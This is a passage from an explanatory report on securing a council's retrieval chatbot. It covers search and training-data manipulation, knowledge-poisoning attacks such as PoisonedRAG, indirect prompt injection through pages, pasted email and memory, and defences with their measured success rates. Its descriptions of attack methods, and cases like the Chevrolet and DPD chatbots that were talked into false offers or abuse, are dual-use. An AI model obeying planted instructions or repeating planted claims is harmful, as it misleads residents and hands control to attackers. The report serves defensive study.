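Both subjects are what researchers call data voids, topics on which almost nothing reliable exists. Germain's article met the retrieval condition because it had no competition, and the generation condition because nothing contradicted it. According to BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini*, roughly 15% of Google searches in 2025 had never been made before, so unusual questions are common in total even though each one is rare. An approved collection has gaps too, but an outsider cannot fill them, and the chatbot can decline to answer.

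Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to displace Germain by publishing an article claiming that she had won a later contest in Paris, but the AI tool she tried to influence still named him as champion. Germain thinks this was mainly because several other pages were repeating his ranking by then, including his own BBC article explaining that it was false. A correction that repeats a false claim can apparently make the claim more prominent in search results.

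Companies use the same method to sell things. Germain cites a study in which ChatGPT, when asked for the best product in a category, cited a company's own blog post ranking itself first in about 44% of its answers. He also found AI tools repeating claims about a medical product from a fake study that a company had put online.

Google has since changed its definition of spam. The old definition covered attempts to make Google's systems rank content highly, and the new one also covers "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026) reported the change on 15 May 2026, and Schwartz compares the two versions in *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*. Sites that break Google's spam policies may rank lower or disappear from the results. Google said the change was meant to clarify that these policies already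 applied to all of Google Search.

Google can penalize a page only after finding it, and Germain's article worked within a day. BGR reports Google's statement that AI Overviews are "99% spam-free". Even if that is accurate, an average over all searches is weak evidence of how much spam appears in answers to the unusual questions where manipulation is easiest.

There are signs of improvement. *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports two findings by the search specialist who first tipped off Germain. AI Overviews' citations of lists in which a company ranks itself first have fallen by 38%, and 83% of the AI answers that do use such a list leave that company out. In those cases the page meets the retrieval condition but fails the generation condition. The figures do not establish whether the new policy caused the change.

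Misinformation can reach a chatbot even when nobody is targeting the chatbot. *UK tax authority plans digital ambassadors to counter AI misinformation* (Rees) describes how search engines and AI summaries began giving businesses wrong deadlines for value-added tax in 2026. HMRC traced the error to one website. Other sites had copied the error, people had spread it on social media, and AI tools had then picked it up. A business that trusted the wrong date could have missed its deadline and paid a penalty.

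The copying made the error harder to detect. A model that retrieves the same false date from five websites appears to have five sources for it, although all five depend on one mistake. HMRC has responded with an alert system called "HMRC Verified" and plans to send officials onto forums such as Reddit to point people to the right information. HMRC says that language models have picked up the corrections, but Rees gives no figures or independent test. A chatbot limited to HMRC's own guidance on GOV.UK would not have retrieved the websites that copied the error.

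### The Pravda network and the question of training data

False documents can affect a chatbot through its training data as well as through search, and the remedies differ. If the search retrieved a false page, the operator can remove the page and the next answer should improve. If the model learned the falsehood in training, removing the page has no effect until the developer retrains the model. Germain's ranking almost certainly reached the chatbot through search, because developers do not train and release new models within 24 hours.

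The distinction is central to a dispute about Russia's Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in many languages. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about 33% of the time. It warned that the network was publishing so much to influence AI models, a tactic some researchers call "LLM grooming".

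Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disputed that explanation in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (*Harvard Misinformation Review*, 2025). They tested four chatbots and found that 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda websites. The references tended to come up on narrow questions that reputable outlets had barely covered, so the researchers blamed gaps in the available information more than successful manipulation.

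The two rates conflict less than they appear to, because NewsGuard chose false claims that the network was known to have spread, and some of its prompts assumed a claim was true or asked for help spreading it. Its figure indicates how chatbots handle those claims under pressure, and the lower figure is probably closer to what an ordinary user would see. An answer that links to a Pravda page shows that the search found the page, but neither audit could establish what the models had learned in training.

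The data-void explanation also suggests a more practical remedy, since an official body can publish a clear page on a subject that only unreliable websites cover, without waiting for an AI company to retrain a model.

### Filtering out planted passages

Most proposed defences act after the search and before the answer, and each depends on some feature of a particular attack. The results below are all for Natural Questions. The tests used different models, so only figures in the same row can be compared.

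| Defence | Attack | Success without defence | Success with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the question before searching | PoisonedRAG, five texts | 97% | 87% |
| Reword the question before searching | Zhang and colleagues, one text | 97% | 91% |
| Remove exact duplicates | PoisonedRAG, five texts | 97% | 97% |
| Add more correct text | PoisonedRAG, one text | 69% | 14% |
| Add more correct text | Zhang and colleagues, one text | 97% | 80% |
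| Filter by word overlap | PoisonedRAG | 88% | 3% |

Rewording the question is meant to defeat planted texts that copy its wording. It achieves little because an embedding represents meaning, so a planted text about appeal deadlines stays close to any question about appeal deadlines. Removing duplicates fails because GPT-4 worded each planted text differently. It would work better on copied web pages like those in the HMRC case, if the copies were exact.

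Filters that look for odd language also do poorly. Zou and colleagues measured perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. The planted texts were fluent, so any threshold that caught most of them also rejected a large share of the genuine passages. Zhang and colleagues used a language model as a detector. It caught 95% of planted texts that contained orders for the model, a separate kind of attack, but it caught only 10% of their own planted texts and wrongly flagged 20% of clean ones.

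The word-overlap filter has by far the best result in the table. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, noticed that PoisonedRAG's texts pack the words of the question and the false answer into a small space. Their filter, FilterRAG, has a small language model draft an answer from each retrieved passage alone. It then calculates

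$$\text{density}=\frac{\text{occurrences in the passage of words from the question or draft answer}}{\text{number of different words in the passage}}$$

To calculate a passage's density, the software counts how often words from the question or draft answer occur in it, then divides by the number of different words in the passage. Words with similar meanings count as matches. The software drops every passage with a density of 0.2 or more. For example, it keeps a council passage with 120 different words and 15 matches, because the density is 15 ÷ 120 = 0.125. It drops a planted text with 25 different words and 12 matches, because the density is 0.48.

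Good official writing can also have a high density. For example, a passage might consist only of the sentence "You have 28 days to appeal a parking fine". Of its nine different words, all except "you" appear in the resident's question or the answer "28 days". Its density is 8 ÷ 9, or 0.89, so the filter would delete the one passage that answers the question. An operator whose pages give short, direct answers would need a threshold much higher than 0.2, or longer passages.

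Edemacu and colleagues found a smaller loss of accuracy. With GPT-3.5 on Natural Questions, the filter cut the attack's success rate from 88% to 3%, but 75.6% of answers were correct, compared with 83.1% in a collection with no planted texts. The threshold also has to be set carefully, because on another test set with GPT-4, lowering it to 0.1 reduced accuracy from 84.0% to 62.4%, while raising it to 0.5 let the attack succeed 54% of the time.

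Whether the filter is worth its cost depends on how many questions an attacker has poisoned. Without it, accuracy in the GPT-3.5 test was 83.1% on clean questions and 10.8% on poisoned ones. If accuracy with the filter is 75.6% on both, the filter raises overall accuracy only when the share of poisoned questions exceeds

$$\frac{83.1-75.6}{83.1-10.8}\approx 10\%$$

The same calculation for GPT-4 gives about 2%. An open-web chatbot might reach such levels on some subjects, but a well-kept council collection should be far below them. The council could still use the filter to flag pages for an officer to read, because a false alarm would then take up a few minutes of the officer's time instead of losing a correct answer.

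A second version, ML-FilterRAG, combines the density with three other measurements, including perplexity, and learns from labelled examples. It kept more genuine passages and reached 81.1% accuracy with GPT-3.5 on Natural Questions. But its training examples included planted texts made to resemble those in the test, an advantage a real operator would not have.

The test conditions also favoured both filters. Each question came with two planted and two genuine passages, and the software passed two on to the model, so enough genuine text was always available. After a full PoisonedRAG attack, all five top passages might be planted, so the software would have to search further down the ranking for genuine ones.

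Edemacu and colleagues tested their filters only against PoisonedRAG, whose texts were not written to avoid them, so the 3% is a result against an unprepared attacker. An attacker who knew about the density measure could write a longer text or use different words. Different words may help, since the attack succeeded 26% of the time instead of 9% when the filter counted only exact word matches. Edemacu and colleagues note that attackers could get past such a filter with synonyms. Zou and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues also ran their standard attacks against each defence without adapting them to it, so a determined attacker might do better than the table shows.

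### Giving some sources more weight

Unlike those filters, source weighting takes into account where a passage came from, and it can act on either condition. A weight in the search ranking, like the ones GOV.UK Chat applies to document types, makes a text from a minor source less likely to reach the model. A label in the context, such as "law" or "public comment", may help the model choose between passages that disagree.

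Weighting sources helps against attackers who can publish only in low-ranking places, such as a new website or the comments under an official post. It is harmful when an attacker has taken over a trusted source, because the planted text gets the source's weight. The scammers who uploaded PDFs to .gov and .edu addresses were trying to benefit from this. The council should therefore attach weights to documents that a named person has approved, and never to a whole web address.

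Weights can also cause wrong answers when none of the sources are false. If the council ranks its policy documents above its news pages, a resident who asks about a temporary closure may get the usual opening hours. An operator should test new weights on everyday questions as well as on planted documents.

### Letting the passages vote

Another approach limits how much influence any one passage can have, whatever it contains. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system called RobustRAG that does this. The model answers the question from each passage separately, and the software then combines the answers. Because two correct answers may be worded differently, one version counts keywords across the answers and has the model write a final answer from the most common ones.

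With five passages and a simple majority vote, the count looks like this if every genuine passage contains the correct limit:

| Planted passages | Votes for 28 days | Votes for 7 days | Answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 28 days |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 28 days |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 28 days |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 7 days |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 7 days |

If one of five passages is planted, it loses the vote four to one, but three planted passages would win. The method should work particularly well against Zhang and colleagues' attack, which plants text that discredits the passages around it. When each passage is considered separately, the planted text has no others to discredit and gets only one vote.

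Voting also works better than filtering against attackers who know about the defence, because they can change the features a filter looks for. Two planted passages cannot win a vote, whatever their wording, as long as the genuine passages produce enough correct votes. Voting fails when the attacker controls most of the retrieved passages. PoisonedRAG's five texts would win by five votes to none, and Edemacu and colleagues make the same objection to defences that combine several answers.

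The larger problem is that genuine passages rarely all contain the answer. Zhang and colleagues examined 50 ordinary questions from Natural Questions and found that for most of them, fewer than three of the top five passages were relevant. In the council's search, only the top passage gives the appeal limit. If one planted page replaces the passage about permits, the vote is one to one, because the other three passages should produce no answer. A model given only the passage about paying within 14 days could even mistake that for the appeal deadline, adding a vote for a third answer.

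The council could require at least three matching votes before the chatbot answers. One or two planted pages could then never make the chatbot give a false deadline, but it would also refuse the everyday question about appeals, because only one genuine passage states the correct limit. Voting therefore suits collections that repeat their facts, such as news archives, and blocks the most correct answers in collections that state each fact only once.

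It also misses answers that depend on combining two passages. Suppose one page gives the time limit for appeals and another explains that the limit starts on the day the notice arrives. A resident who asks for their last day to appeal needs both. Generating five separate answers also takes five calls to the model instead of one, which raises the cost of each question.

To stop repetition from adding votes, the software could allow one vote per author or original source instead of one per passage. Five texts from the same account would then count once, and so would five websites that copied the same VAT deadline. The software can easily check accounts in a closed collection. On the open web, it would have to work out which page copied which, and an attacker can register several websites under different names.

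For the council, the votes may be more useful for detecting conflicts than for choosing the answer. In a well-kept collection, approved passages should rarely give different appeal deadlines. When they do, the software can withhold the deadline, link to the official page and alert an officer, who can check which passage has a valid approval. If a resident has already received a wrong answer, tracing tools such as RAGForensics can help identify the text behind it. But if an attacker has changed the deadline on the appeals page itself, the software will find no conflict, because the false deadline gets the only vote.

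## Instructions hidden in retrieved or user-supplied text

Besides stating a false deadline, a planted page can contain instructions for the model, such as to send every resident with a parking question to a certain phone number. If the model follows them, the attacker has carried out a prompt injection. The injection is indirect when the instructions arrive in a retrieved document and direct when the user types them.

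### Why a model may obey a document

The model receives instructions, passages and questions as one sequence of text, so it has to infer which sentences to follow. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) calls such input "boundary-less".

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares prompt injection with a similar database weakness that has a much better remedy. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text separately so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it handles every token in the same way.

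A model can also follow an instruction in a document by accident. Hines and colleagues warn that a model may act on text meant for a human reader, and official pages contain many instructions of this kind. If a council page includes an instruction for call-centre staff to ask for a reference number before discussing a fine, the chatbot might demand one from residents.

An injected instruction changes the model's task, whereas a false document, such as those in PoisonedRAG, misinforms a model that is otherwise working as intended. The instruction could make the model leave out its source links, recommend a company or refuse every question. Correct passages may not help, because the instruction does not have to contradict them. But an officer can recognise a sentence addressed to a chatbot without knowing the right deadline, and software often can too. The detector that missed most of Zhang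 and colleagues' false texts caught nearly all the planted texts that contained instructions.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea of indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues showed that hidden text on a web page could steer the Bing chatbot in the browser's sidebar when it read the page. The possible harms they list include data theft, fraud, malware and manipulated answers. Several of these are most serious when the model can send emails or use other software. For a chatbot that only answers questions, the main dangers are manipulated answers and fraud, such as a link to a scam site presented as official advice.

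### The routes open to users

A closed collection keeps strangers' documents away from the model, but users can still supply text in several ways.

Users can manipulate a chatbot through their typed messages alone, as two early cases show. In December 2023, a visitor to a California Chevrolet dealer's website told its chatbot to agree with whatever the customer said, then got it to accept one dollar for a new car. In January 2024, a customer of the delivery company DPD who was trying to find a parcel got its chatbot to swear and to write a poem criticising the company. DPD blamed a system update and switched off the AI part of the service.

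A closed collection would not have prevented either case, because neither answer depended on a document. In both cases the user asked for the bad answer, so the main harm was to the company's reputation, whereas the other routes can harm a user who has done nothing wrong.

A resident who receives an email about a parking fine might paste it into the chatbot to ask whether it is genuine. This lets whoever wrote the email put text into the model's input. Greshake and colleagues cite an exploit in which a website added an instruction to text that visitors copied from it, so a user could paste the instruction without noticing.

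Uploaded files give an attacker more places to hide an instruction. David C gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling a recruiter's software to approve it. Greshake and colleagues built an example with an instruction hidden in an image.

**Links that pre-fill a question.** Some chatbots accept a question as part of a web address, so clicking a link opens the chatbot with the question already typed or even sent. Anyone who persuades a resident to click such a link can choose what it asks. The link leads to the real council website, so checking the address would not reveal the problem. If the council needs such links, its software should wait for the resident to read the question and press send.

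An instruction the model accepted in the first message usually stays in the context and can still affect the reply to the tenth. An attacker can also spread an instruction over several messages that each look harmless, which could defeat a guardrail that checks only the latest one. If the software takes the conversation history from the user's device, the user may be able to rewrite the chatbot's earlier replies. According to DSIT, GOV.UK Chat stores questions and answers in its own database, which is a safer source for the history.

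Some assistants save notes from one conversation for use in later ones. Greshake and colleagues warn that an injected instruction copied into these notes would carry over too. A resident who pasted a malicious email into the chat in March could get altered answers in June, and the June conversation would contain no sign of the cause.

Closing the collection and switching off uploads leaves most of these routes open:

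| Route | Who may have written the text | Still open? |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The user | Yes |
| Pasted text | Anyone whose text the user copies | Yes |
| Uploaded file | Anyone who made or edited the file | No |
| Pre-filled link | Anyone who gets the user to click | Yes, if the chatbot accepts such links |
| Earlier turns | The user, or the author of text pasted earlier | Yes |
| Saved memory | Anyone whose text reached an earlier conversation | Yes, if the chatbot has a memory |

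Someone with an editor's stolen password can still add an instruction to an approved page. A public chatbot needs the question and usually the conversation history. It can often work without pre-filled links and saved memory, and removing them has little downside.

### Training models to rank instructions

Developers can train a model to prioritize instructions by their source. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's approach. The operator's system prompt ranks highest, followed by the user's messages, then text from tools, such as search results. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it is compatible with the higher-ranked ones. For example, the council's chatbot should answer in Spanish if a resident asks it to, but should ignore an instruction to do so in a parking page.

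Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts, placed the parts at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. They treated every instruction in a web page or other tool output as conflicting, which is also the right rule for a collection of approved documents.

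The new model was up to 63% more robust against attacks than a similar model trained without these examples, and up to 34% more robust against kinds of attack left out of the training. Describing the ranking in the system prompt worked much less well, so an operator needs a model whose developer has trained it this way. The training also made the model refuse some harmless requests that resembled attacks, and Wallace and colleagues expected powerful attacks to keep working.

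Ranking instructions depends on correct labels. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains that a model trained to rank instructions gives more influence to any text with a trusted label, and cites attacks that forge such labels inside tool output. Operators can also mislabel text. In the example prompts that Hines and colleagues published, the untrusted document is inside the system message. Such a model might then give a sentence in the document the operator's authority. The council's software should therefore label passages as tool output, or use whichever label the model's developer provides for untrusted text.

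Pasted text is harder to handle because the label shows who sent it, not who wrote it. When a resident pastes an email, any instructions in it get the same rank as the resident's own. The council could add a separate box for pasted documents and rank its contents lower, but some residents would still paste into the ordinary one.

*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and treats violations at the top as more serious. More levels could help an operator separate its own pages from user-supplied text, but the software would still have to assign each text to the right level.

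### Marking and separating untrusted text

An operator who can't retrain a model can change how documents look to it. Hines and colleagues, at Microsoft, call this spotlighting. They tested it with 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing an instruction to ignore the task and reply with a single keyword. These are the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo when it summarised the documents:

| Method | What the software does | Attack success rate |
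|---|---|---|
| None | Inserts the document unchanged | About 50% to 60% |
| Delimiting | Puts a symbol before and after the document | About half as high |
| Datamarking | Replaces every space with a special character | 3.1% |
| Encoding | Rewrites the document in a code such as base64 | 0.0% |

In each case the system prompt also explains the marking and tells the model not to obey the marked text. Without marking, this warning had little effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Delimiting is the weakest method because an attacker who learns the symbols can insert them to make the document appear to end early. Datamarking marks the text throughout, so any instruction hidden in it is marked too. Encoding is suitable only for capable models, because GPT-3.5 Turbo understood encoded documents much less well than plain ones.

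The results were worse when the models answered questions about a document, which is closer to what the council's chatbot does. With datamarking, the attack still succeeded 8.0% of the time against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1.0% against GPT-4.

Marking might work for a different reason from the one its inventors gave. According to Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), inserting markers mainly breaks up the tokens of an attack's trigger words, so the model is less likely to recognise them as an instruction. If so, the model has not necessarily learned where the text came from, and marking would probably work poorly against attacks in some languages. Public services that answer in several languages should test marking in each one.

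Separate input channels take the idea further by also changing the model. *StruQ* (2024) places instructions and data in separate parts of a structured query and trains the model to follow only the instruction part. The resulting models resisted a wide range of attacks written by people, but were less secure against attacks that a computer had optimised by trying many variations.

*SecAlign* (2024) instead uses preference training to teach the model to favour a response to the genuine instruction over a response to the injected one. Optimised attacks succeeded less than a quarter as often against it as against StruQ. They had succeeded 89% and 97% of the time against two undefended models.

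*A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), an independent test of versions of Llama 3 8B trained with each method, found that both lost some usefulness, contrary to the original claims. On a scale where 1 means complete success, attacks on the StruQ model scored from 0.07 to 1.00, depending on the attack and test set. The "channels" are still labels within one sequence, so their separation depends on the model's training and not on a physical barrier like the one in a database.

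### Detecting instructions with a classifier

A classifier is a separate program that labels text as safe or suspicious before the model sees it. Operators can add one without changing their model, and it may stop careless attacks. But attackers can phrase an instruction in endless ways, and David C advises particular caution about filters that look for known bad phrases.

False alarms are a serious problem when the classifier removes the whole document. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports a test of PromptGuard, a widely available classifier, used to protect an agent (a model that can take actions with software tools). Under one kind of attack, PromptGuard blocked slightly more injections than the best new training method, but the agent completed only 16.19% of the users' real tasks because PromptGuard also discarded data the agent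 needed.

Official guidance could cause many such false alarms, since council pages ordinarily contain sentences like "Send the completed form to this address". As with the word-overlap filter, the council could use the classifier to flag pages for an officer to review, in this case before publication. It would still have to check pasted text during the conversation.

### When attackers adapt to the defence

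Most of these defences look good when researchers test them with a fixed set of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who could adapt. The attackers proposed an attack, scored the result, kept what worked and tried again. Some used software to do this, and more than 500 people took part in an online competition.

Most of the defences failed over 90% of the time, though the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The main results for injection were:

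| Defence | Approach | Success rate of adapting software |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Separates instructions from data | 100% of the cases tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | 96% |
| PromptGuard | Classifier | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting, and Meta SecAlign's developers had reported 2%. Many of the successful attacks did not look like attacks, and some presented the harmful action as a routine step that the user's task required. A classifier strict enough to catch them would also reject many genuine documents.

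The rates can't be compared, because Nasr and colleagues used each defence's original test. The attackers also had plenty of computing power and, in the classifier tests, could see the classifier's confidence score. A council's opponents would usually have less. Someone who edits an approved page can't try thousands of versions without leaving a long history of changes. A user who attacks through the question box can make far more attempts, so the council should limit how quickly one person can send messages. David C also recommends logging enough to notice suspicious activity, because attackers usually need several attempts to refine an attack.

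On a selected set of cases, the software succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one human attacker succeeded in every case. An operator who tests only with software may miss attacks that a patient user would find.

Training on more successful attacks doesn't necessarily help. Help Net Security reported on researchers who used two automated tools to attack the same small model, then retrained the model separately on each tool's successes. One tool had found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. Against three new kinds of attack, the model trained on the larger set did worse. In its worst result, 19 of 40 tasks were hijacked, compared with 11 for the other model. The same pattern appeared in three of four such comparisons.

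The researchers think the larger set mostly contained rewordings of the same few tricks. Forty tasks is a small sample, and they had chosen tasks that the unprotected model was known to fail. Still, operators should ask a supplier how many different techniques its tests covered, as well as how many attacks.

### Limiting what a successful injection can do

None of the 12 defences permanently removed powers from the component that reads untrusted text. Designers who take this approach assume that some injections will succeed, and limit what those injections can achieve. David C quotes the rule that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. If a resident pastes in a stranger's email, the model should then be able to do only what the council would let the stranger do.

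For the council's chatbot, such a design could work as follows:

1. The software searches the approved collection using the resident's question, before any model reads a passage.
2. The answering model receives the passages but has no tools. It cannot search again, send messages or save anything to memory.
3. The software builds the source links from its own record of what the search returned, and removes any other web address from the answer.
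4. The software compares phone numbers and payment details in the answer with a list that officers maintain, and withholds the answer if one is missing from that list.

The checks in the last two steps are ordinary code, so no wording in a document can stop them from running. DSIT states that GOV.UK Chat does not take actions or make decisions for users, which is already an important limit. Its router also selects from a fixed list of responses, so an instruction that manipulates the router can only make it select the wrong one.

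Services that need a model that can act can divide the work between two models. One reads the pasted email and may return only a reference number and a date, in a fixed format. The other can look up the fine but never sees the email. The email's author can still supply a false date, but cannot give orders to the model that has access to the records. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft has developed FIDES, a system that controls the flow of information between parts of an agent to reliably block indirect injections.

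These designs protect a chatbot's actions much better than its answers. The council's answering model must read the passages and write the answer, so an instruction in a passage can still make it give a wrong deadline of 7 days or leave out the right to appeal. Checking answers against a fixed list of deadlines would catch the wrong deadline, but ordinary code would struggle to detect the omission. If a chatbot only gives information, its answers are the most likely target, so the operator still needs tight control over the document collection and a model that resists hidden instructions.

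Letting the model search repeatedly also weakens the design. If GOV.UK Chat's planned "agentic loops" let the model request new searches after reading passages, an instruction in one passage could influence which passages the model retrieves next. Greshake and colleagues saw a model run further searches for evidence supporting an injected claim. Restricting every search to the approved collection would limit the damage, and the software could also keep the first set of passages in the context.

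### How often injections succeed in 2026

The newest models resist injection much better than those in the studies above. Developers publish injection test results in system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards. The figures are easy to misread because they depend on the setting, the kind of attacker and the number of attempts.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.99% of direct injection attacks and 99.79% of indirect ones. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, resisted 96.23% of the indirect attacks. If the newer model's rates held in live use, 10,000 attempts of each kind would produce about one successful direct attack and 21 successful indirect ones. However, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes of the earlier model's results that such percentages describe attempts in a test,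 not the chance of a breach in a live service.

The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses to train its models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes the attacker as a way to find weaknesses on a larger scale than people can. A model may resist attackers like the one it trained with better than unfamiliar ones.

An outside test gave a higher figure, though it allowed more attempts. The security company Gray Swan used 1,810 selected attacks in which untrusted content contained instructions for an agent to do something harmful, such as steal data or make a payment. With safeguards on, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

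Anthropic reported lower rates for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from a Gray Swan benchmark in which attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. However, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 20.0% in Anthropic's results and 27.0% in OpenAI's, so the two companies' tests must have differed in some way. Opus 5's 2.0% therefore cannot safely be compared directly with GPT-6 Astra's 8.5%.

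The number of attempts matters because even a low success rate adds up. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$P(\text{at least one success})=1-(1-p)^n$$

For $p$ = 0.2% and $n$ = 15, this gives 3.0%, a little above the 2.0% that Anthropic reported. The gap is much larger for an older model, for which The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7% on one attempt and 63% within 100, while the formula gives 99%. Attempts are not independent, because some situations are easy to attack and others resist every attempt. The formula is therefore more useful for showing why single-attempt rates mislead than for predicting the risk.

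The setting can matter more than the model. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, according to VentureBeat. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was still 57.1%.

The success rate also depends on the attacker. In the Gray Swan benchmark that Anthropic reported, 0.5% of single attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded. When Gray Swan's adaptive tool attacked the same model in a coding environment, 7.03% of single attempts succeeded without safeguards and 2.09% with them, VentureBeat reports. The settings differed, but the gap is consistent with Nasr and colleagues' finding that testing with fixed attacks underestimates the risk.

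Gray Swan now publishes a comparison of models, which avoids some of the difficulty of comparing different companies' cards. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports a success rate within 15 attacks of 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, with Anthropic's models close behind, and 94.3% for Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for another open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A council that runs an open model on its own computers to protect residents' privacy may therefore face a much higher risk of injection.

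These tests mostly measure whether an agent takes a harmful action. They do not measure whether a chatbot given five retrieved passages will omit a sentence from its answer because one passage contains an instruction to do so. OpenAI's two categories, a user trying to override the rules and third-party content reaching an agent, also don't clearly cover an honest user who pastes in a hostile email. An operator has to test these cases on its own chatbot, with its own prompt and the exact model version it uses. DSIT's October 2025 record for GOV.UK Chat lists Claude Sonnet 4, so the rates for Opus 5 are weak evidence about the system described there.

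### Whether the weakness can be removed

David C argues that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is, because language models do not distinguish between instructions and data. Training, marking and detection are all attempts to impose that distinction. He calls the models "inherently confusable" and advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks instead of waiting for a complete fix. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, it may not be a good use for a language model.

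Others are more hopeful. *SecAlign* says its results hint that models can be made secure against injection, but Nasr and colleagues later defeated Meta SecAlign, a newer model from the same line of work. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a stronger result, that none of the attacks on Anthropic's browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. It also notes that OpenAI had said the previous December that the problem might never be fully solved.

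No attack succeeded in 129 scenarios, which is impressive but does not prove that the success rate is zero. If the true rate were 2.3%, a random sample of 129 scenarios would still contain no successes about 5% of the time. Future attackers will also choose scenarios that the testers did not think of.

The disagreement partly depends on what "solved" means. A bank that lets a model make payments needs some assurance that no wording can trigger an unauthorised one. Falling attack success rates cannot provide that, but a design that keeps untrusted text away from the payment system might, even if the model remains easy to confuse. An information service can accept a small failure rate if it would accept similar errors from other causes. For the council, an injection that works once in 10,000 hostile attempts is probably a smaller danger than an outdated parking page, though that would change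 if the council let the chatbot cancel fines.

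## Finding out why a wrong answer was given

A resident sends the council a screenshot of its chatbot saying, "You have 14 days to appeal." The correct limit is 28 days. The error could come from an old page, a planted page, a hidden instruction, the model's training data or something the resident typed. If staff edit the parking pages and restart the chatbot straight away, as they will want to, they could destroy the evidence that distinguishes these causes.

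### What to save first

The council can limit the harm by blocking questions about appeals, and change nothing else until someone has made copies.

The most useful record is an exact copy of the context the model received for that answer. An investigator can't reliably rebuild it later from the question and the system prompt, because staff may have edited the prompt since. The copy should include the whole conversation, with any pasted text or uploaded files, and a note of whether a link pre-filled the question.

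For each retrieved passage, the log should record an identifier, the similarity score and a hash of the text. It should also list the next 20 or so passages, which ranked too low to reach the model. If the right passage is missing from the context, this list shows whether it just missed the cutoff or ranked much lower. A dated snapshot of the index, or enough old page versions to rebuild one, lets the investigator repeat the search as it would have run on the day of the wrong answer.

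The configuration should be recorded with the same care. A name like "Claude Sonnet" covers several models, so the log should use the full identifier, as DSIT does when it lists GOV.UK Chat's language model and embedding model. The embedding model is easy to forget, but replacing it changes every similarity score. The council also needs the versions of its system prompt, filters and search settings in use that day, the router's label for the question, every guardrail decision, and the edit logs for pages and settings.

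GOV.UK Chat keeps users' questions, its answers and the details of each model response for 12 months. Investigators need these details because the chatbot calls a model several times to produce one answer, and the fault may lie in the call that classified the question. DSIT's list of stored items does not include the retrieved passages or old versions of the index, which changes daily. If the operator keeps neither, an investigator could read an old answer but could not be sure which text it was based on.

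Keeping conversations puts users' privacy at risk. GOV.UK Chat stores only questions that pass its check for personal data, but that check looks for patterns such as phone numbers, so a message describing someone's debts, illness or immigration status can pass. DSIT says the stored data is encrypted and that only AI team members with permission can read it, which reduces the risk but still leaves a year of such messages in one database. Most of what an investigator needs, such as passage identifiers, hashes and settings, is not about the user. The council could keep those technical records for several years and the conversations for a few months, and suspend deletion for any conversation that someone complains about. With a shorter period, however, a conversation may be deleted before the resident knows to complain, because they may only discover a wrong deadline when a debt collector writes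 to them.

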